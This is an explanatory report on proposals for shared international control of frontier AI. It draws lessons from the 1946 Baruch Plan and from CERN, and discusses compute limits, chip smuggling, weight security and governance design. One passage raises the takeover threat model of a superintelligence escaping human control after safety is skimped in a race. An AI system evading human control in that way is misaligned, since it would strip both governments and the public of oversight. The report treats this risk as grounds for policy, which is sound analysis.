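# Shared control of frontier AI: proposals that neither the United States nor China would dominate

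## What there is to control, and what it would mean to share it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current ones can write software, help with research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in building them, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry. Each government fears what the other would do with a decisive lead, and researchers and policy writers have drawn up plans under which neither would have one. Some plans would hand the most powerful models to a single international project, much as the American government proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Others would leave the models with national programmes and send in inspectors, or forbid the most dangerous work.

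The proposals all aim for shared control, an arrangement in which no state can decide alone how to build, use or stop frontier AI. How far any plan could achieve this depends first on what a model consists of and who owns the equipment used to make it.

### How a frontier model comes about

A finished model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and a comparatively short program that runs them. Developers start with random weights. They feed the program trillions of words of text and other data, have it predict what comes next, and after each batch adjust the weights to make its predictions slightly better. In later stages the model practises tasks such as programming, and developers reinforce whatever led to success. Then they test it and decide whether to release it. The weights fit on a few hard disks, but producing them takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running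 for weeks or months in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city.

The computing power that goes into training and running AI is called compute. Its basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it uses. The time a run takes follows from a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

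Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work; the rest is lost while chips wait for data or for one another. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take roughly 290 days on 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard for comparison. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, of which 4 × 10^14 are useful at that utilisation. The cluster therefore delivers 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second and needs 2.5 × 10^7 seconds to finish the run. Twice as many chips at the same utilisation would take half as long.

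An agreement could limit the number of chips, their speed or the total FLOP, and inspectors could in principle check the first two. Utilisation is harder to measure, since it depends on the skill of the engineers. The formula also leaves out how much capability each FLOP produces. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a FLOP limit will allow more capable models each year unless somebody lowers it.

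Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a price range of tens of thousands of dollars a chip, so the 100,000 H100s in this example would cost billions, which few organisations can pay. Yet they amount to less than 0.6% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. A state with a large chip stock could assign that many to a project it hides from the other parties to an agreement, without emptying its commercial data centres.

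### The points of control

Chip production is the tightest bottleneck. One Taiwanese foundry fabricates most of the chips in AI data centres, and Nvidia designs account for over 60% of total compute, according to Stanford HAI. The United States already exploits this bottleneck through export controls that bar China from buying the most advanced chips, but smugglers get around them. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Outsiders therefore can't estimate the number of smuggled chips even to within a factor of five. If 660,000 worked as one cluster at the utilisation assumed above, they could finish the 10^27 FLOP run in 44 days. The chips are surely scattered among many buyers, so this is the fastest they could do it rather than a forecast.

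The data centres that house the chips are large, conspicuous and fixed on some state's territory. Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The best-known developers mostly rent their compute, OpenAI primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A government that wanted to stop a training run could therefore approach the company that owns the compute as well as the developer. Overseeing only the frontier developers would not be enough, because most AI compute is probably outside their hands, as Epoch AI concluded in a separate analysis, and some of that capacity could switch to training.

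Training decisions cover whether to start a run, its size and purpose, and whether to call it off. Nothing physical marks the moment someone makes one, so control depends on rules inside the organisation and on staff who follow them or report colleagues who break them.

After a training run ends, controlling the model means controlling its weights. Anyone who copies them has the model and can run it on far less hardware than it took to train. Guarding weights is an ordinary security problem, such as limiting who can log in or carry out a disk, except that a single failure may be permanent.

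The last point of control is release and use. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can refuse customers, watch for misuse and cut people off. A company that publishes the weights gives up these controls, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. From January 2026 the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of model capability, so restricting the use of a closed model may only briefly delay wider access to its capabilities. A rival with paid access can also collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. The American government accuses China of doing this on a large scale.

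Control is strongest at the chip end of this chain, but it is also least selective there, because a cap on chips holds back hospital software along with weapons research. Rules about particular uses are far more precise, but they fail as soon as the weights leave the developer's control.

### How large the American lead is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI published this estimate, based on customs records, in October 2026. The gap is widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of those chips are weaker models.

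Other measures give somewhat different results. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, which exclude smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips may make up about a third of China's AI compute, which would put the Chinese total near two million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about that much compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, in the AI chips it makes with Google. Domestic production will not close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. By the formula above, and at equal utilisation, a training run that takes one month in the American centre would take about fourteen months at Horinger.

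The American lead is much smaller in the models themselves. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. US government evaluators tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models. These findings can all be true, because a few points on a test may represent half a year of work, and a model can come close on general tests and still lag badly on a particular skill. British and American government institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and found that it performed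 well below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

By late November, Ahmed (2026) described a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. All these comparisons rest on models available to outside testers. Outsiders can only guess what either country's laboratories are running internally, so anyone negotiating over who is ahead lacks important information.

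### How a state can dominate without a majority

Dominance here means one state's ability to get its way despite the others. The obvious source is votes. A state with a majority can decide what is done, and a state with the only veto can block whatever it dislikes. If two rivals each hold a veto, either can halt the work, so nothing can be built unless both agree.

A second source of control is physical possession of the assets. A third is the ability to leave and take the assets, or to threaten credibly to do so. Either can make the voting rules almost irrelevant.

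Suppose five states run a joint AI project with 20% of the votes each, but state A has supplied 70% of the chips and hosts them on its territory. If the other four vote to halt a training run, A's government can use its possession of the chips to override them, by sending police to the data centre and telling the engineers to carry on. A also has leverage without using force, because it would lose less than the others if it left. Say the next run would take the whole project 100 days. If A left with its chips and a copy of the weights, it could do the run alone in about 143 days, while the other four, with 30% of the chips, would need about 333. Leaving would delay A by about six weeks and the others by nearly eight months. All five states can work this out, so A will tend to win the votes it cares about, including some that nobody calls because the outcome is plain.

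The United States already exercises this kind of power over Chinese developers without any joint institution. For two years those developers had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. The newsletter article *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three at once in November 2026. A Chinese negotiator would presumably want to know what would stop them from doing the same to a partner.

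A fair allocation of votes is therefore not enough, and any design for shared control must also meet three conditions. The parties must be able to detect cheating, such as a hidden training run or a stolen copy of the weights, early enough to respond. The likelihood and consequences of getting caught must outweigh what a state could gain by cheating. And the institution must be able to act before the models it governs are superseded.

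### Why share, and why refuse

Much of the case for sharing control concerns systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race to build superintelligence is dangerous in three ways.

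One risk of racing to build superintelligence is losing the race. At most one country can win, it may not be the United States, and a state that held superintelligence alone might be able to dictate to all the others. Middle powers, the states outside the two leaders with enough money, talent or control of chip supply to matter, have reason to dislike that outcome whoever wins.

War is another risk. Governments can't measure each other's AI capability the way they count missiles by satellite, so two of them may each believe they would win a war. One may also fear that the other's AI is about to find its submarines and mobile launchers, and strike before that happens. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, because countermeasures are available. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear can also start a war, which seems right.

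Both sides could also lose the race, because developers in a hurry skimp on safety and a superintelligence that escaped human control would rule over both. People in the industry share this worry. In July 2026, according to the Washington think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

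These are good reasons not to race, but they do not by themselves justify a joint institution. Rendall and colleagues recommend both unilateral and cooperative safety measures, and doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right about China, the United States could slow down somewhat on its own.

Some objections to sharing control would apply even among governments that trust each other. A body that needs the consent of twenty governments to buy chips or replace a director will be slow, and if private companies overtake it, it will no longer control anything worth sharing. If it succeeds and holds the world's only frontier models, any government or faction of its own staff that captures it will face no rival able to resist. Remedies for slowness tend to worsen the danger of capture, because a director who can act quickly is subject to fewer checks.

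The most influential objection in Washington is about China in particular. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. The AI company Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which the Chinese Communist Party is close behind. It urges tighter chip controls and action against distillation to bring about the first. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that outcome, though the argument does not depend on that interest. The United States has seven times China's share of compute, so it would give up far more than China by accepting equal votes, and would give it to an authoritarian state.

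In return, the United States would get Chinese restraint and some means of checking on it. How much that is worth depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is, and many people want both the restraint and the American lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September 2026 essay for keeping the chip restrictions and also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, describes Washington as choosing between a deal with Beijing and serious enforcement of the controls, and considers a middle path more likely.

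## The 1946 plans for an international atomic authority

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had promised to seek international control of them. The United Nations had just set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American delegate needed a proposal to present there. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work one out. They were David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb; and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries, including Chester Barnard.

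*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international agency own every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for a bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) look to the episode for lessons about AI. They call it a rare moment when influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

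### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium as its explosive. Uranium-235 is a scarce form of uranium, which enrichment plants separate from the common form. Reactors make plutonium from uranium. Both materials can also fuel power stations. The consultants unanimously concluded that the popular idea they had started from would fail. Under that idea, each country would run its own mines and plants, promise not to make bombs, and let inspectors check.

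Their main technical reason was that building a power station and building a bomb require mostly the same steps. An inspector at a lawful reactor would have to find out what the operator meant to do with the plutonium, and whether any was missing. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of one common type would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would check staff as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of scientists and probably students. They would need to understand the technology as well as the operators did, since nobody can search intelligently for a kind of factory they have never heard of. The consultants feared that such dreary work would attract the sort of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads. Constantly questioning a country's good faith would also breed suspicion, and a government that suspects its neighbour has a motive to start a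 secret programme.

International ownership would make inspection much simpler. If only the agency may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". An agency that built and ran the world's reactors would also attract good engineers, who would notice things an auditor would miss. The plan still included inspection, mainly as a worldwide geological survey. If the agency suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the state to grant access.

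These rules make it easy to judge a mine once somebody has found it, but they help less in finding a hidden one. The consultants relied on the programme's size for that, because they thought nobody could conceal a whole programme from mine to bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, nevertheless surprised most American intelligence and military planners, as Zaidi and Dafoe note. Those planners had none of the access that the agency would have had, so the surprise doesn't refute the consultants, but it suggests that their confidence depended heavily on the right to inspect.

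### Safe work, dangerous work and spoiled fuel

The consultants called their agency the Atomic Development Authority and reserved only dangerous work for it. They defined an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into explosive, or making the weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives therefore all counted. The Authority would do the explosives research itself, because it could hardly recognise a new route to a bomb unless it knew the field better than anyone else.

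Governments and companies would keep the rest, mostly under licence. Hospitals could use radioactive tracers, and universities could run small research reactors. Countries could operate power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts on fuel leased from the Authority, provided the fuel was "denatured", or mixed with a substance that spoiled it for bombs and was hard to remove. To divert the fuel from one power station, a state would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant from the fuel, and build weapons plants. Barnard and colleagues thought this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs. Each kilowatt from a safe station would require about one more from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel, so roughly half of all atomic power would stay under international control.

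Within two weeks of the report's publication, General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, called in leading scientists to review how much safety denaturing offered, according to the State Department press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe say denaturing is technically impossible, which is about right for plutonium but too strong for uranium. Most of today's power stations burn uranium with a low share of the explosive form, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. The consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

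### Seizure as a warning

The consultants admitted that no international guard could defend the Authority's plants against the host country's army. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government which seized those on its soil would face others with similar facilities. If four powers each hosted a quarter of the plants and one seized its share, the other three would have good reason to pool theirs, giving them three times as much. The seizure would also alert everyone at once. The consultants estimated that the seizing state would still need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war, according to the fuller text of Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*.

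Dispersing the plants addresses the risk that one country could dominate by possessing them. But the protection starts only once they have been dispersed, and in 1946 all the large plants were in the United States.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch spoke to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority, its monopoly on explosives research and the proposal to spread plants among countries, but left more room for private companies in mining and refining.

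Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, each of five great powers, including the Soviet Union and the United States, could veto such penalties in the Security Council. Baruch wanted an exception: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

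Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the threat of war would have been the only real sanction against a great power under any voting rules. Abolishing the veto would have removed a violator's legal cover, but that seems a small gain for a clause that Moscow was certain to oppose.

### Who gives up its advantage first

Both American versions had the same basic sequence. The United States would release some theoretical information during the negotiations, more once the Authority existed, and the design of the bomb last. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and finally weapons work. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would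 still be well placed because it would have the plants.

The plans set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop once the control system was working and the punishments were in place. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up the bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. American forces were demobilising fast, and Washington saw the bomb as its counterweight to the Soviet troops in Europe.

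Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, described how this looked from Moscow in a passage that Zaidi and Dafoe quote. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its science had progressed or how much uranium it had. Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to keep negotiating. A survey of Soviet deposits and laboratories could also have been used to choose bombing targets. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN agency.

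Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that put disarmament first. His text, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would require states to give up atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. According to *Atomic Energy*, a July 1946 newspaper report in Papers Past, Gromyko said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he called the American emphasis on inspection greatly exaggerated.

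Each side proposed a sequence of steps in which the other would take the first large risk. The table shows roughly where each side would have stood if either agreement had collapsed after its first stage.

| | American order: survey and controls first | Soviet order: destroy the bombs first |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Still has its bombs and plants, and knows where the Soviet uranium is | Has lost its bombs, but has the knowledge and much of the industry to make more |
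| Soviet Union | Has revealed its deposits and its progress, and has no bomb | Has revealed little, has the larger army, and can carry on in secret |

The United States could have undone its loss by building new bombs, although Europe might have been exposed in the meantime, whereas the Soviet Union could not have made its deposits secret again. Smaller steps would have reduced the risk at each stage, but a single survey can reveal a great deal. The size of the American stockpile, still only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, was a similar secret.

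### The vote, and whether any version could have succeeded

The Soviet Union gave some ground in the autumn of 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes an October letter in which a Soviet scientific adviser called his own side's position weak because it appeared to reject verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union would have kept its veto.

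The UN commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. An American chronology published by ICAAD dates the vote to 30 December 1946. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

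Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. Clearer policymaking would probably not have saved it. Any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence. In their view, the plan could have succeeded only if history had been very different, perhaps if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been equal in both conventional and atomic arms. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

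I doubt that any version of the plan would have won agreement with Stalin in power, but there are reasons to be less sure. Baruch's additions made agreement harder, and Truman came to regret appointing him. Stalin accepted inspection, at least on paper. Historians also know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case. The failure also doesn't show whether the Authority itself would have worked, because it was never set up.

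American overconfidence also played a part. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium and could not quickly process lower-grade ore, and many officials expected the monopoly to last for years. The consultants had estimated that the situation would change profoundly in five to twenty years, but the Soviet test came after three and a half. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. In the arms race that followed, the American and Soviet arsenals together passed 10,000 warheads by 1959.

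### The same design for AI

In an AI version of the plan, advanced chips would take the place of uranium. Every frontier project needs them, and they come from even fewer places than uranium ore does. An AI authority would buy or register the output of the few factories that can make them, and lease chips to users on conditions. Data centres large enough to train frontier models correspond to the reactors and enrichment plants, so the authority would own and staff these data centres.

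The list of dangerous activities would consist mainly of training runs above some limit in FLOP. Companies could still train smaller models and run approved ones under licence. An unlicensed cluster of, for example, 50,000 advanced chips would be a violation whatever its owner used it for, so inspectors would not have to examine the code. The authority would also study dangerous capabilities itself, for the same reason the Atomic Development Authority was to study explosives.

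With data centres spread over several countries, a seizure could give the warning that the consultants wanted. If a host government expelled the foreign staff or cut the site's connections, the other members would know within minutes. Denaturing is harder to apply to AI. The nearest equivalent is a model from which developers have removed dangerous knowledge or skills, but anyone who has the weights can often train these back in, at far less cost than training a new model.

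### Where the comparison breaks

The theft of a model's weights may be harder to detect than the theft of plutonium. A thief needs kilograms of plutonium, which would be missing from the store, but can copy weights without removing the original and use the copy wherever there are enough chips. Even an open seizure would give much less warning than in 1946. The consultants and Baruch both counted on about a year between the loss of a plant and the arrival of a bomb, but a government that seized a data centre with the weights on its disks would have the finished model the same day. The authority could split the weights among countries so that no host had a full set, but the model would then run more slowly, and a host could still use the seized chips to train another, however long that took.

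Ownership is the other large difference. The American government owned its bomb plants and could in principle sign them over, but most AI compute belongs to private companies. Buying the world's whole stock would cost around $500 billion at an assumed $30,000 per H100-equivalent, not counting buildings and power supplies. Most of these chips do ordinary commercial work, whereas uranium in 1946 had few civilian uses. An authority could leave the smaller data centres alone, but their owners could then link them together or move the chips, so it would still need to inspect lawful businesses, which the consultants had designed their plan to avoid.

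The 1946 planners could also set a stable boundary on what the authority would control, because any bomb needed uranium at some stage of its production and a fairly definite amount of explosive material. A limit on AI training compute, measured in FLOP, would have to keep falling as training methods improve, and each cut would bring more private activity under an AI authority's control.

Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, while the accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory. They add that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point like this, so governments are more tempted to keep advancing it. They were more hopeful about politics, describing relations among today's great powers as much less zero-sum than those of 1946. They wrote this in March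 2021, before Washington cut China off from the most advanced chips, and their view now seems too optimistic.

An agreement on AI would be easier in one respect, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones, whereas in 1946 only the United States had the bomb. Neither government would be giving up a finished weapon in return for a promise. But the United States has far more compute and would still worry about giving up its advantage first, while China would worry that a survey of its chips and data centres could guide export controls or sabotage.

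### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

Some campaigners want to revive the Baruch Plan. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has ten non-governmental organisations and more than 40 advisers. Its members include PauseAI Global and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. Its president, Rufo Guerreschi, wants a treaty led by the United States and China that would, at a minimum, reliably prevent superintelligence and grave misuse, and would reduce the global concentration of power and wealth. He convened the coalition in July 2024 and reports $60,000 in funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

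The coalition's strategy centres on persuading President Trump. Guerreschi argues that a treaty would be useless without both Washington and Beijing, and that because Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for global AI governance, Trump's consent is what is missing. The coalition has written a memo of more than 350 pages on people who might persuade Trump, including JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon, and was counting on four Trump-Xi summits planned for 2026. Guerreschi also cites polls in which 77% of American voters support a strong international AI treaty. But Xi's calls for governance are weak evidence that he would accept foreign ownership or inspection of Chinese data centres. Stalin also told an American journalist, in October 1946, that strict international control of atomic energy was necessary.

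The coalition blames the failure of 1946 partly on how governments negotiated, and it proposes a constituent assembly, a meeting that writes a constitution. A group of states would first agree on a mandate and voting rules. Their delegates would then draft a charter and adopt it by majority, so no single government could block the text as the Soviet Union did. The precedent is the American convention of 1787, whose constitution took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had approved it.

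A majority can adopt a charter but can't make a great power join. Rhode Island, the smallest state, held out against the US Constitution until 1790 and gave in while the Senate was threatening to cut off its trade. In an AI assembly, the most likely holdouts are the two countries with most of the chips, and the other members would have little to threaten them with. Guerreschi would address this by bringing in Trump and Xi at the start. That is sensible, but the two leaders will then want a say over the voting rules, and they are unlikely to accept rules that let smaller states outvote them on their own laboratories.

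Other critics doubt the goal itself. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Its example is the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects plants but does not own them. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the failure as a sign of how strongly states resist giving up sovereignty, and suggests measures to make doing so politically easier. Guerreschi would reply that partial rules leave some laboratory free to build what the others have renounced, and that even a perfect safety technique won't help unless every frontier developer has to use it.

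He also concedes that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that ends in global dictatorship. He replies that careful design of the treaty and the negotiations would make both outcomes unlikely. The 1946 consultants also took this worry seriously and wanted to keep as much as possible in national and private hands. They could do so because so much useful atomic work was harmless. The frontier models that an AI authority would hold are far more useful than bomb material, so the danger of capture would be greater.

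## Consortia modelled on CERN

Seven years after Baruch's speech, European governments agreed to share a nuclear laboratory, the European Organization for Nuclear Research (CERN). Unlike Baruch's plan, it succeeded. CERN runs particle accelerators near Geneva, which smash particles together so that physicists can study what matter is made of. Many proposals for an international AI laboratory use CERN's name, though few adopt its rules.

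### What the members of CERN agreed to

CERN's founders set its rules in a July 1953 treaty, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960). Each member state has one vote in the governing Council, whatever it pays. The Council decides ordinary questions by a simple majority of the states voting. It needs the votes of two-thirds of all members to appoint or dismiss the Director, and of every member to admit a new one. The staff may not accept instructions from any government.

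CERN's members pay in proportion to their average national income over the previous three years. The founders capped any one state's share at 25% of the basic programme. On the first scale of contributions, Britain and France each paid 23.84%, West Germany 17.70% and Greece 0.97%. The eight smallest of the twelve contributors paid about 24% between them, yet they had enough votes to dismiss the Director against the wishes of Britain, France, West Germany and Italy. The large contributors later gained a little protection, as the *Convention*, as amended in 1971, now requires two-thirds of the states voting to approve the budget instead of a bare majority.

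Large states could accept these rules because they had little to lose by them. CERN may do no work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or make them generally available, so Soviet physicists could read about a discovery as soon as British ones could. A state that won a vote might get its preferred experiment funded. The founders allowed members to leave after seven years, but a state that left would lose the use of the accelerator and take away nothing that the others didn't also have. Members could also withhold any information whose release they thought would harm their security, so Britain, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, could keep its weapons research separate.

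CERN is weak evidence that hostile powers can share a laboratory, because neither superpower was a member. Its members did include France and West Germany, which had recently been at war, and communist Yugoslavia. Political conflict has also disrupted cooperation there, even though the research is harmless. CERN's members suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and ended cooperation with Russia in November 2024.

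A frontier AI laboratory could hardly follow CERN's rule on publishing results. It would have to publish the weights of its models, and anyone could then use them for cyberattacks or weapons research. If the laboratory kept the weights secret, every member would want to know who held them and who could order their use. Members would then find it much harder to accept one vote per state. Under CERN's 1953 rules, the United States would pay a quarter of the budget, the maximum share, and have the same vote as Norway.

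### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI at a summit in Geneva in 2017. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. The catalogue covers at least four different ideas, according to a comment under the forum post *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*. The post's author wrote the comment with the AI model Claude.

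One proposal is for a public laboratory that would act as a counterweight to AI companies. In *CERN for AI*, CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI researchers, has called since 2018 for publicly owned AI infrastructure in Europe. Its plan is also called the "AI moonshot", according to CEPS's *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence*. In March 2024, the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a narrower "CERN for AI in Science".

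Marcus wants an institute for safety research, which he still favoured in 2024 in *A CERN for AI and the global governance*. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier also argues for an international body to study the risks of AI. Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that no single global institution does this, although several countries have national institutes. Such a body would need privileged access to AI companies' models, so its usefulness would depend on the companies' cooperation.

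Others use the comparison with CERN to mean pooled computing. Baldi (2024) wants a facility for academic researchers on the scale of CERN's largest accelerator or the James Webb Space Telescope, arguing that university clusters with budgets of $10 million to $100 million are at least ten times too small. Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network and the EU's InvestAI programme have both used the comparison, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

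The remaining idea is a joint project to build frontier models, which in some versions would be the only project building them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has long hoped for something like this. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and described an international equivalent of CERN where the best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together, as quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026).

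Companies and governments now make the decisions about the most powerful models, and only a joint frontier project would take those decisions out of their hands. A public laboratory would add one more developer, and pooled computing would help academics. A safety institute could warn about a dangerous model but not stop anyone from training it.

### A European laboratory

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory that would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and build its own large models. The laboratory is meant to be capable of frontier work eventually, though not necessarily at the start.

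The founding members would be the EU countries, the rest of the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and have access only to low-security research and products that run in the cloud. The laboratory could expel a member for passing technology to outsiders.

Each country would have one political representative on the main board, and the European Commission might have a seat to break ties. Votes could depend partly on how much each country invests, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the Executive Director and approve large training projects and important releases, but would not manage daily work. Two boards of independent experts would advise it. One would audit whether the laboratory kept to its mission, and the other would examine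 how safely the laboratory scaled up and released models. The laboratory would publish a model's weights if the risks were low, license them to selected firms if the risks were higher, and keep the most dangerous models on its own servers.

Petropoulos and colleagues chose political representatives over scientists because they expect governments to seek influence anyway and would rather they did so openly. That is sensible, but the proposed funding rules could still let one country dominate. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that countries hosting the data centres might pay for that infrastructure themselves. If those payments counted as investment, a host country would have both extra votes and physical possession of the chips.

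The laboratory's legal basis would be Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to set up joint undertakings for research. These can accept public and private money, admit non-EU countries and set their own salaries. The main attraction is speed. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas CERN's founders took more than two and a half years to get from their first agreement to a treaty in force. EuroHPC then had trouble finding staff, and auditors reported that it had hired only 21 more people, for a total of 36. Petropoulos and colleagues trace its administrative problems to unclear governance rules and separately warn against copying the hiring restrictions it chose to adopt.

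This speed requires giving up some of the features that made CERN independent. *The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science|Business, lists reasons European AI researchers had given for CERN's success, including an intergovernmental treaty, purely public funding, and freedom from control by industry or the Commission. It criticises the Commission's own AI initiatives for having none of these features. Petropoulos and colleagues would also do without a separate treaty, and they would accept money from companies but give them only an advisory role.

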